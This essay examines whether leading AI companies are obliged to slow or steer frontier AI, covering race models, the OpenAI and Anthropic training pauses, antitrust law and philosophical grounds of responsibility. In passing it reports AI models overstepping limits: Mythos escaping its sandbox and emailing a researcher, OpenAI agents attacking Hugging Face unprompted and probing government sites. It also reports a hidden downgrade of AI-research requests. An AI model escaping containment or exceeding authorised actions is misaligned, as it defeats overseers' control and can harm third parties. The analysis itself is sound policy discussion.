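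In his October post, Amodei wrote that by holding Mythos-class models back from general release between February and June, "we likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". There is some evidence for this. If the February models were about as good as Fable 5, Anthropic could have had the best model on public sale for about two months before GPT-5.5 arrived. By the time Anthropic released Fable 5, it was level with GPT-5.5 on Epoch's index.

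There are reasons to discount the claim a little. Ramez Naam, whose analysis Mowshowitz discusses in *Claude Mythos #3*, put Mythos only narrowly ahead of OpenAI's models, although Ryan Greenblatt doubts that Naam's method is meaningful. Chips were also scarce that spring. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* argues that the shortage probably contributed to the decision to restrict access. If Anthropic couldn't have served the whole market anyway, it gave up less by declining to. A company that withholds a model can also keep using it internally, and withholding it doesn't make it easier for rivals to match. Anthropic did give up sales and public standing, but it may have kept most of its technical lead.

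### Warnings and the attention of governments

The company with the most capable model is often the first to see what can go wrong with it. For example, Anthropic disclosed that its model Mythos had escaped from its sandbox, a closed environment for testing. The researcher found out when the model unexpectedly emailed him.

New dangers can appear at any company near the front, though, not only at the leader. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, without being asked to. Amodei cites the incident as one of his two reasons for proposing a slowdown in September, and says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

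A warning also has to arrive in time. The post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* accuses the company of breaking its own policy, which requires it to explain how a significantly more capable model changes its assessment of risk. People have to believe the warning, too. Big Technology asked whether "most dangerous" had become a way of signalling "most powerful", and Tech Trenches lists several Anthropic warnings that came shortly before or after a product launch or financing event, though it admits it can't prove that anyone timed them to coincide. Because a leader's warning also advertises its product, independent tests like those of the AI Security Institute do a lot to make the warning credible.

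Governments took Mythos seriously. Within days of the launch, senior US financial officials met the heads of major banks to discuss it, according to the advocacy group ARI. In July the government launched Gold Eagle, a programme for finding and patching vulnerabilities faster. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* links the programme to the surge in vulnerability reports that followed Mythos and OpenAI's cyber programmes. Being first probably mattered at the start, since Mythos could do something officials hadn't seen before, but by July they were responding to several companies.

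A developer near the front can put a danger on a government's agenda, but it doesn't decide what the government does next, and officials may respond by restraining the developer. ARI concluded that independent checks before deployment should replace voluntary oversight run by the developers. The June order against Anthropic's newest models was the first time the administration had made an AI company restrict a model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. In California, Amodei says, Anthropic argued for a stronger version of Senate Bill 53 than the state passed.

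### Safety research with the best models

A leader can also use its best model to make AI safer, either by studying how the model misbehaves or by having it do some of the safety research. Amodei argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He calls current models a gold mine of insight into what goes wrong. If he is right, safety research benefits from capable models, but a researcher could learn almost as much from a model that is three months old. Outside researchers could do the same work if the leader gave them access to its model.

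Anthropic has begun to reserve some time for safety and security work. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it can use the model for this work but will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research falls into each category, and that no outsider is known to check that it keeps to the 14 days.

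Being first matters most when a danger appears only in the most capable model, because only the leader can study the problem before rivals run into it. This research helps the leader influence the direction of AI only if it publishes what it learns and others use it. A company that keeps its safety methods to itself makes its own model safer but doesn't change how others build theirs.

### Values and refusals

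Many companies build products on a frontier developer's model, so the model's refusals limit what they can offer. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, the documentation stated that the model would pass some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model without telling users. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers complained. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, instead proposed that the company with the top-ranked model should not use it to work on frontier AI, while everyone else should be free to. A day after the release, Anthropic said it would make the safeguard visible to users.

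Anthropic was deciding how much help other developers would have in building their own systems, which is about as direct as leverage over the pace of AI gets. But a refusal only denies users what they can't get elsewhere. A developer refused by the leader could go to a rival a few months behind and give up only part of the capability. Anthropic's strict biological safeguards are an example. Amodei says that competitors sometimes win customers by advertising more permissive models, so Anthropic loses business while some of the users it refused get their answers from another company.

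The silent version of the Fable 5 safeguard didn't have this weakness, because researchers who don't know they are getting a weaker model have no reason to switch. While the downgrade was hidden, Anthropic's influence over them came more from keeping it secret than from its lead.

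## Whether a leader can afford to slow down alone

People who ask a leading company to steer AI often want it to slow the field down, as well as adopt good hiring practices or give defenders early access. Philosophers generally accept that "ought" implies "can", so a company that cannot slow the field has no duty to do so, even if it has influence in other ways.

A leading company that slows down can hold the frontier back for about as long as its lead, and for longer only if its rivals slow down too. If a company with a three-month lead stopped all its research, the best system in the world would stay the same for about three months, until the runner-up passed it. If two companies are level, as Anthropic and OpenAI roughly were in June 2026, one of them can stop completely and the frontier will keep moving.

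### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how much safety teams choose when they are racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's *s* is its chance of avoiding disaster.

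Each team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity, or how much it minds a rival winning. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care which team wins safely, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by *D*. The leader chooses a safety level of *s*. The follower can still win, but only with a safety level below *s* − *D*. Since that level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, undercutting is worth slightly less than *s* − *D* to the follower. If it holds back, the leader wins and the follower can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. Undercutting is the better choice whenever

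*s* − *D* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader can therefore hold its safety at *D*/*e* but no higher. If *D*/*e* is 1 or more, it can take every precaution and still win.

Take a lead of 0.3. With an enmity of 1, the leader can afford a safety level of only 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. With an enmity of 0.5, it can afford 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. These are the follower's options in the second case:

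| Leader's safety | Follower's payoff from undercutting | Follower's payoff from holding back |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | just under 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | just under 0.3 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | just under 0.5 | 0.40 |

How much a leader can slow down depends on how badly its rivals want to beat it, as well as on how far behind they are. Complete safety reduces a team's capability by one unit, so if it would delay the team by ten months, a lead of 0.3 is three months. With an enmity of 1, the leader can spend only those three months on safety. With an enmity of 0.5, it can spend six, twice its lead, because the follower would rather lose to a fairly careful leader than win by being reckless.

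Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) apply the model to another idea, a promise by every company to give away part of any extremely large profits. If each company pledged half its winnings and valued the donations as highly as the money it kept, an enmity of 1 would have the same effect as an enmity of 0.5. The leader in the example could then raise its safety from 0.3 to 0.6. The gain would be smaller if the companies valued the donations less.

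More competitors make the race more dangerous, and, surprisingly, more information does too. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the average chance rises to 67%, because teams that learn they are close in capability cut their precautions. With a third team, it rises to 75%. In a later model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting an industry among more companies also shifts its resources towards speed, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

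### How real companies differ from the model

If the formula held exactly, two teams that were level would take no precautions. Anthropic and OpenAI were about level in June 2026, and both delayed some of their training later that year, so some of the model's assumptions must be wrong for them.

The model's most obvious simplification is that one team wins once and the race is over. In reality, the lead keeps changing, and companies that lose it go on selling their models and try again. Losing one round hurts a company much less than it does in the model, so the company can be more cautious. The model also treats a disaster as hurting every team equally. A smaller accident mostly hurts the company that caused it, through lawsuits and lost customers, which gives even a selfish company a reason to be careful when a rival is close behind.

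In another respect the model is too optimistic. In the model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so everyone is safe if the winner is careful enough. But in reality a company in third place can also build something dangerous, and the leader's precautions do nothing to prevent that.

The last important difference is that each team in the model chooses its safety level only once. Real companies can see that a rival has slowed down and respond, and a leader that slowed down would be hoping for that response.

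### When rivals might slow down too

In January 2026 an interviewer at Davos asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask when two profit-seeking companies would manage to stop. In their model, each company gains from being ahead, but advancing the technology risks a disaster that would end both companies' profits. When the risk is low, each keeps going whatever the other does, but when it is high, each wants to stop if the other stops.

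If two competing companies can each see immediately when the other stops, neither will go beyond the level of technology where the danger of continuing outweighs the profit, even for a company whose rival has stopped. A company that stops at that level can therefore count on the other to stop too. Both may race until disaster strikes if they detect each other's stopping too slowly, or if each has too little trust that the other is rational enough ever to stop. Faster detection can also backfire, because it tempts each company to wait for the other to stop first.

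Stopping for good is very different from a six-week delay. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady pace. They find that if the danger is great enough, the leader will pause in its own interest once it gets too far ahead of safety research, while the follower keeps racing until it catches up. When the danger is low, both companies race. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can last.

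This is encouraging, because a leader doesn't have to be altruistic to pause alone. But the result depends on the companies believing that the danger is high, and nobody knows which of these cases describes the AI industry. Restraint is also harder to sustain if companies can keep new models secret for a while, because cheating becomes more attractive when a company can build a bigger lead before the other reacts.

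These findings seem to conflict with the earlier result that information makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because companies in Fudenberg and Koh's models can respond to each other's restraint. In the earlier model, a team must choose once, so learning that a rival is close only gives it a reason to cut corners. Since real companies can respond, the newer models are a better guide here, and a rival most needs to see evidence that the leader has actually slowed down.

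There is also a little evidence from people playing a simplified race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants chose unsafe development more readily when they were behind, and that their choices depended on what their opponent had just done. If executives behave similarly, a leader that eases off might make its followers less reckless. But executives may behave differently, because they have boards, investors and billions of dollars to consider.

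### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported the first pause on 18 August. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a developer rewards a model for doing tasks well. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them for weaknesses and expand its monitoring. It continued with smaller training runs but kept its largest planned run on hold until it had more evidence that the model was behaving as intended. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it restarted that run on 28 August.

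The second pause, in late September, covered the training of OpenAI's latest models. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It also expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

Both pauses followed security incidents in which OpenAI's models went beyond what the company had authorised. In August, OpenAI also had early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's own safety framework. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that Altman said progress had sped up significantly and that OpenAI was keeping a commitment to step in when its models' capabilities began to outpace its ability to make them safe.

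OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had taken substantial engineering work and had added significant costs and delays to its frontier research. It estimated that the new monitoring raised the computing cost of the monitored activity by about 20%. The company also postponed its stock market listing until at least 2027. Altman told Fortune this was because 2026 would be an "ill-advised moment" to go public.

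OpenAI paused mainly to fix problems in its own systems, so these pauses are better evidence for the care claim than for the steering claim. But they show that a company near the front of the race can stop important work for a couple of weeks without collapsing or dropping out.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's slowdown had a more public purpose. On 30 November, in the essay that outlined possible legislation, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said the delay was to protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) against theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. According to The Straits Times, he said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic acted "to hold ourselves to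 a higher standard of safety". He said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes how Anthropic used the delay. Over several months it moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams responsible for reinforcement learning, pre-training and running models, and it was moving more than 100 others. It began to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and it was reviewing its training data and practice tasks. Amodei said the delay had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Smaller-scale research continued throughout.

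The essay also announced the 14-day wait, which is meant to give researchers time to study a new model before it helps build the next one. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says the company may lengthen it. Fourteen days is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require. The Straits Times sees the difference as a sign of pressure from investors to keep up.

Anthropic had also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. The pause on releases is the easiest of these measures for outsiders to check, since a launch is public. It may also do the least to slow research, because a company can keep learning from a model it doesn't sell.

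### How much the delay slowed anything

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", given how short leads are. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, about 6% of the length of the delay. He thinks his group's model slightly underestimates the effect.

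These claims are compatible, because a delay can be expensive for a company without slowing the field much. Customers may get the next Claude six weeks late, which matters to Anthropic's business, while its researchers keep making progress by other means.

Lifland expects more from the 14-day wait if Anthropic keeps to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. He estimates that it would push back the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The wait has a larger effect than the delay because it would apply to each new frontier model, so the lost time adds up. All these figures come from a model with wide uncertainty, but the comparison between the two measures is probably more reliable than the exact numbers.

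The first objection to Anthropic's account is that nobody outside the company can confirm it. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the day training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The account does have some support, because Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, that it had recently chosen to delay pre-training a new model "for more than a month". Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did move something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Still, investors did not learn whether the delay achieved anything.

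The 14-day wait is harder to check because it leaves no public evidence comparable to a launch date or a prospectus. An outside evaluator with access like an employee's could examine which research used the new model, but Amodei's essay doesn't mention keeping or publishing a record of that use. This matters even to people who fully trust Anthropic. If Fudenberg and Koh are right, rivals are more likely to match restraint they can see, so a secret slowdown would do less to slow them.

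A second complaint is that Anthropic kept shipping products. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Tech Trenches concludes that the models currently bringing in revenue arrived on schedule, while the delay affected a training run nobody can see. This is a fair criticism of anyone who says the company stopped. But delaying the next model would not stop Anthropic from releasing models it had already trained, and Amodei has always distinguished pacing from halting. His position is weaker on competition, because new products also push rivals to respond, and the delay did nothing about that.

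Investors also didn't seem to regard six weeks as a disaster. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway, so the rise is poor evidence that investors approved.

Google is the most awkward case for a company that slows down in the hope that others will follow. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the last on 18 November. Google says the last one ranks first on an index of coding agents. Critics of Amodei's essay took the releases as proof that his company was slowing down alone.

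That conclusion is too strong, because all four releases came before Amodei's announcement on 30 November and so can't show how Google responded to it. They do show that Google was still moving quickly while Anthropic waited, and that a rival was close enough to take advantage of a longer delay. Amodei's best reply is that he never expected six weeks to hold back the industry. He presents Anthropic's measures as a first step towards following rules he wants governments to impose on every frontier developer, and hopes the measures will be useful to other companies.

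Rivals have been much quicker to match promises that don't require them to slow down. When Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September, Altman quickly pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. No company is known to have delayed a training run because a competitor delayed one. OpenAI paused before Anthropic did, but Anthropic didn't cite OpenAI's pauses as a reason for its own.

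### The employees' statement

Many people who build these systems had already concluded that one company's restraint wouldn't be enough. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warned that progress could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They said that every company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of AI development across the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

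Senior leaders signed too, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Some of them can influence how fast their own companies move. The short leads of 2026 support the claim that no company can slow the whole field by itself, but a company can slow itself, as OpenAI and Anthropic showed within months.

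Some of the signatories' comments come close to the second claim. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". But unwillingness doesn't remove a duty the way inability does. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government got involved. A leader that can't slow the field alone may still be able to help create the conditions in which everyone slows down, and nothing in the statement excuses it from trying.

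Countries face the same problem with somewhat longer leads. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If every American company stopped and Chinese companies continued, they would probably be advancing the frontier within a year. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and so would probably need international coordination. But Amodei worries that if the United States held back under an agreement and China broke it, China could gain enough of an advantage to dominate. Both concerns depend on whether each country could check what the other was doing.

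The US government showed little interest in a slowdown that autumn. After OpenAI's September pause, President Trump told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China by a lot.

### Antitrust and joint slowdowns

If one company can't slow the field, several could agree to slow down together, but in the United States this may be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements to limit output. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to delay their next models by three months, they would be agreeing to keep better products off the market.

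An agreement between AI companies to slow down might be illegal even if their motive is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule that stopped engineers from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. AI companies could try to distinguish their case, for instance by agreeing on safety standards and letting each company decide how fast to meet them. But The Business Times reported in September that it was unclear whether the authorities would allow coordinated pacing.

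Amodei wants exemptions that would let companies coordinate in specific areas. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or for legislation before addressing safety, according to AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*. He is right about publishing safety research and about anything a company does alone, including pausing its own work. An exemption matters mainly when companies want to make their restraint conditional on each other's. Judging by the race models, that is also when restraint is easiest to sustain.

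Smaller developers have reason to be wary of such an exemption. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies in one country would decide how fast the technology could advance. He argued that commercially aligned companies must not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". An agreement that slowed everyone equally would also preserve the current ranking, which would benefit the leading companies most.

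Competitors have more freedom to ask for a law than to make a private deal. Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* in 1961, US courts have generally protected companies from antitrust liability when they jointly lobby the government, even for rules that would reduce competition. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore campaign together for a compulsory waiting period, even if a private agreement to wait might break the law.

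## Why greater power might bring greater responsibility

Rival companies may be free to campaign together for a compulsory waiting period, but that doesn't show they would be wrong to keep quiet. Premise (3) is that an organisation with leverage over grave outcomes has duties that others lack, and premise (4) is that steering AI is one of those duties. Both are moral claims, so evidence about leads and delays can't settle them.

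Philosophers have faced much the same problem over climate change. In *Global Justice and Climate Change*, the political philosopher David Miller (2008) warned against assigning the obligation to act to humanity as a whole, because each person or group can then pass it on to someone else. A useful principle has to specify what particular agents must do.

Miller also observed that negotiators appeal to whichever principles of fairness suit them. AI companies could easily do the same. A company that has promised nothing can say that companies are responsible only for what they have promised, and one in third place can say that steering AI is the leader's job. Miller sees this as more than hypocrisy, since nobody who argues from principle can openly propose that everyone else should act while they do nothing. Still, it is sensible to test a principle on cases involving swimmers and factories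 before applying it to Anthropic or OpenAI.

An organisation could have a special responsibility for any of five reasons: it is able to help, other people are vulnerable, it has contributed to the danger, it has made a promise, or it takes part in the system that produces the danger.

### Capacity

The strongest swimmer on a beach seems to have the greatest responsibility to save a drowning child. Miller's 2001 article *Distributing Responsibilities* discusses this idea as the principle that responsibility for fixing a bad situation should be assigned according to each agent's capacity to fix it. If the leader in AI can steer AI more effectively than anyone else, it has the largest share of the responsibility under this principle.

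Miller pointed out that "capacity" mixes how effectively someone can help with how much helping would burden them. The strongest swimmer may be terrified of the water, while someone slightly weaker could go in without distress. *The Capacity to Aid* (2019), a blog post on the article, replies that this burden is separate from capacity. If two people are equally able to save the child, they have equally strong duties, even if one would ruin her work clothes doing it. Fear reduces a swimmer's capacity only if it might make her freeze.

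The distinction is useful because AI companies often mention what they would lose by holding back. Lost revenue, like ruined clothes, usually makes steering expensive but no less effective. But a company that lost so many customers and researchers that rivals stopped paying attention to it would also have lost some of its capacity to steer.

In a later essay, *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, Miller doubts that being able to help is enough to create a duty. He argues that another person's need and my ability to meet it always give me a reason to help, but that turning every such reason into a duty could leave people with very little freedom. For example, a surgeon who could always save one more patient would never be allowed to go home. He thinks the duty to rescue normally depends on being physically close to the victim, partly because the victim then has no other rescuer. When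 several people could help, he thinks the duty belongs to the group until its members divide it fairly.

This objection is serious when the duty falls on a person with a life to lead, but weaker when it falls on a company. A frontier developer can assign some of its staff to the problem while the rest carry on, and the danger comes from its own line of business. Very few other organisations could do the job instead. So capacity may well create a duty here, provided the demands have some limit. That limit is hard to specify. According to Miller, the usual view is that the burden on the rescuer must be significantly smaller than the harm to the victim, but this rule would allow almost any demand if the harm is a global catastrophe.

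### Vulnerability

According to *The Vulnerability Principle*, the philosopher Robert Goodin holds that agents acquire special responsibilities to protect other people to the extent that those people are specially vulnerable to the agents' choices. In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), Goodin uses this principle to argue that we have duties to many more people than those we have made promises to.

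This principle can give a different answer from capacity. Suppose two engineers are equally able to repair a dam, but only one has seen the crack. The people downstream depend on her in a way they don't depend on her colleague. A company that discovers a new kind of dangerous behaviour in an unreleased model may be no better than its rivals at fixing it, but everyone depends on that company until it tells them what it found. The maintainers of important software depended on Anthropic in this way when it decided who could use Mythos, and they soon depended on OpenAI's safeguards too.

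The more developers there are that could cause a catastrophe, the less any of them can excuse itself by pointing to the others. The public is vulnerable to every frontier developer at once, so any one of them might object that nobody specially depends on it. That objection would be reasonable from a rescuer, since a patient with five doctors needs only one of them to be competent. But developers that could each cause a catastrophe are more like five people drilling holes in the bottom of a boat, whose passengers need all five to stop.

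The public's vulnerability therefore supports a strong duty of care for every developer, whether or not it leads the field. It is a weaker argument for a duty to steer AI, because the public depends much more directly on a company's own model than on the company's influence over its rivals. The clearest exception is when only one company is able to give a warning.

Goodin's later paper, *What is so special about our fellow countrymen?* (1988), treats special responsibilities as a way of assigning general duties to agents who can carry them out effectively. For example, states usually look after their own citizens, but refugees have no state to protect them, so other states still have a duty to help. Similarly, if no institution is protecting people from an AI race, the companies can't assume that someone else will. They might do the most good by helping to create such an institution. Tronto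 notes in *Vulnerability* that Goodin's argument is consequentialist, meaning that it judges arrangements by their results. On that view, the leading company should keep this responsibility only if it would protect people better than a regulator could.

### Contribution to the danger

If a factory pollutes a river, it should pay for the clean-up. Miller gives two reasons for this principle: it discourages pollution, and it treats agents as responsible for their effects on the world. He extends it to groups, so that members of a team share responsibility for the costs the team imposes on others. The same thinking can apply before any harm occurs. *Distributing Responsibility* (Tadros 2020) describes a widespread view that an agent's responsibility for a threat affects what others may fairly impose on that agent to avert it.

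A company in an AI race adds to the danger both by building a model that could do harm and by making its rivals hurry. Taking care with its own model addresses only the first problem. A factory that keeps its prices low by dumping waste may push its neighbours to do the same. Filtering its own waste is then a good start, but most of the pollution it caused comes from the other factories. By the same reasoning, a company that has sped up its rivals has to steer AI development by influencing their pace or practices.

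The best reply to the view that a company owes the world only careful conduct needs only the ordinary idea that people should repair the damage they do. It doesn't rely on a general duty to help strangers, which some people reject.

A company that contributes to an AI race isn't excused just because the race would have happened without it. Suppose two factories each dump enough poison into a river to kill all the fish. Each can truthfully say that the fish would have died anyway, and if that were a good excuse, neither would have to pay. It is harder to decide how much each should pay. Jubb, in *Contribution to Collective Harms and Responsibility*, also doubts whether contributing to a collective harm always creates special responsibilities.

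In *Applying the contribution principle*, Barry (2005) asks what agents should do if they are unsure whether, or how much, they have contributed to a problem. He looks at how courts handle uncertainty by deciding who has to prove what and how strong the proof must be. AI companies could follow a similar rule, where weak evidence that a company had contributed to a problem would be enough to require a public warning, but stronger evidence would be needed before it had to give up a product.

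A company could also claim that it has reduced the overall danger by bringing better practices to a race that was already under way. Anthropic gives a similar account of why it exists. If the claim is true, the company is like a factory that takes in dirty water and returns it cleaner, and it has no duty on this ground to repair harm. But nobody can observe what the race would have been like without Anthropic.

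Miller points out that most of the people responsible for early carbon emissions are dead, so the burden would fall on their descendants. This problem is much smaller for AI, because the companies in the AI race still exist and many of the people who started the race still run them.

### Promises

Some philosophers think that special responsibilities come only from commitments people choose to make, and *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* presents this as the main rival to Goodin's theory. Promises have the advantage of being definite. Amodei and Altman both promised to admit embedded evaluators, so their companies are obliged to do so whether or not they have the leading AI system.

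A careless company can avoid a duty based on promises by promising nothing, while a conscientious one takes the duty on. A company can also announce that its promise no longer applies. Goodin's principle helps with the second problem, because he explains the duty to keep promises partly by the vulnerability of those who rely on them. If researchers took jobs because of a safety commitment, or legislators put off a law because of one, the company can't drop it as though nobody had relied on it. This doesn't help with a company that never made a promise, so promises can add to the other grounds for responsibility but can't replace them.

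### A share in the system

In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005) tried to explain why shoppers and retailers might have a responsibility for sweatshops on the other side of the world. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought from more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. The factory owners at the bottom of such a chain could often truthfully say that they would go out of business if they paid workers more. Young thought courts should punish managers who had workers beaten, but that this would leave the industry's pressures in place.

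She proposed that everyone whose actions help keep an unjust system going shares a responsibility to change it, even if they have done nothing blameworthy. They can meet that responsibility only by acting together, since no single shopper or factory can change the industry.

Frontier developers make the same excuse as the factory owners, that a less careful rival will beat them. Young's model is attractive because it gives them a responsibility even though the excuse may be true. If competition stops a company from slowing down alone, the company should join others in changing the terms of competition. Young mentions a common argument for labour laws, that they let decent employers treat workers well without being undercut by less scrupulous ones. A compulsory waiting period would similarly protect a developer that wants to be careful.

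For Young, a structural injustice exists when institutions together put large groups under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation, while giving others the chance to dominate or grow rich. Someone who thinks the AI race endangers billions of people and enriches a few companies could call it unjust in this sense, though someone who thinks the risks are small would probably disagree.

In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Young offered four considerations for working out what each participant should do: power, privilege, interest and collective ability. Gunnemyr (2020) explains them in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*. In the case of AI, a leading developer would have more responsibility because it has more power, and so would investors and well-paid researchers because the race has made them privileged. People endangered by the race have an interest in changing it, and Young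 thought people in their position often understand the harm best. Groups that can already act together, such as the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, have collective ability.

Gunnemyr argues that taking part in an unjust system is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a responsibility to change it. Activists against the trade in rhino horn don't take part in the trade, but they seem right to think they have a responsibility to oppose it. A garment worker does take part in her industry, but it would be wrong to demand that she speak out if she would lose her livelihood by doing so. He also finds it odd that, for Young, capacity matters so much to what people should do but not at all to whether they are responsible. He thinks people who take part in unjust systems usually have responsibilities for other reasons, such as causing the injustice, benefiting from it or being able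 to reduce it.

He is probably right about that, but a frontier developer meets all three conditions, so the objection doesn't help it. Young's description of the duty is still useful. Market pressure is a reason to organise with others, and a company that has changed only its own conduct hasn't fully met the duty.

A different complaint is that Young's model is too gentle. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* argues that it plays down the culpability of American voters, who kept the Iraq war going by re-electing George W. Bush. AI executives might also prefer to talk about a race that nobody controls than about their own culpability. But Young wanted her model to work alongside blame, so a company that concealed a dangerous incident would still be at fault, whatever the pressures on it.

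### Who owes what

The five grounds give duties to different organisations, and the duties end at different times:

| Ground | Who has the duty | When it ends | Does it include steering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Whoever can do most at a tolerable cost | When someone more able takes over | Yes |
| Vulnerability | Whoever others depend on | When they no longer depend on it | Mostly not, apart from warnings and help in creating a protector |
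| Contribution | Everyone who raced | When they have repaired their share of the danger | Yes, because racing speeds up rivals |
| Promise | Whoever promised | When they have kept the promise or the other side releases them | Only if they promised to steer |
| Shared system | Everyone who takes part, especially the powerful | When the system changes | Yes, together with others |

Having contributed to the race is the strongest support for premise (4), but this applies to every company that raced, including those that have since fallen behind. Capacity gives the leader a larger duty than the others, but critics can reasonably doubt that it creates a duty on its own. The best argument for the steering claim combines contribution and capacity. A company that has raced owes the world some effort to make the race safer, and if it is also best placed to do so, it should do more than the rest.

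Miller's later theory is a precedent for combining grounds in this way. According to Dzah's thesis on the theory, Miller lists six connections between an agent and a problem, including causing it, benefiting from it and being able to solve it, and considers them together. Brooks, in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, objects that under Miller's theory, those who caused the suffering may escape having to relieve it. This objection matters little for AI while the companies that raced to develop it are also the ones best able to steer it. It would matter more if a government took over the steering, because taxpayers might then pay to control a danger that the companies had created.

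### Five harder cases

Suppose a small weather-forecasting company accidentally discovers a training method that gives it the most capable AI model in the world. It never wanted to lead, didn't race to get there and has made no promises. The accident doesn't excuse it from responsibility, since a passer-by who finds a child drowning in a pond is also there by accident and still has a duty to help. Miller thinks people may avoid places where they might have to rescue someone, although he has a low opinion of those who do. But once they come across a victim, they can't end their duty by walking away.

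So selling its model to the highest bidder wouldn't end the forecasting company's responsibility. It can hand the problem to somebody more competent, which is probably the best option for a small company. Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, points out that a ship's captain is responsible for getting the passengers to port safely, as well as for trying to. Responsibility for the outcome would be too much to ask of a company that never agreed to take on a role like the captain's.

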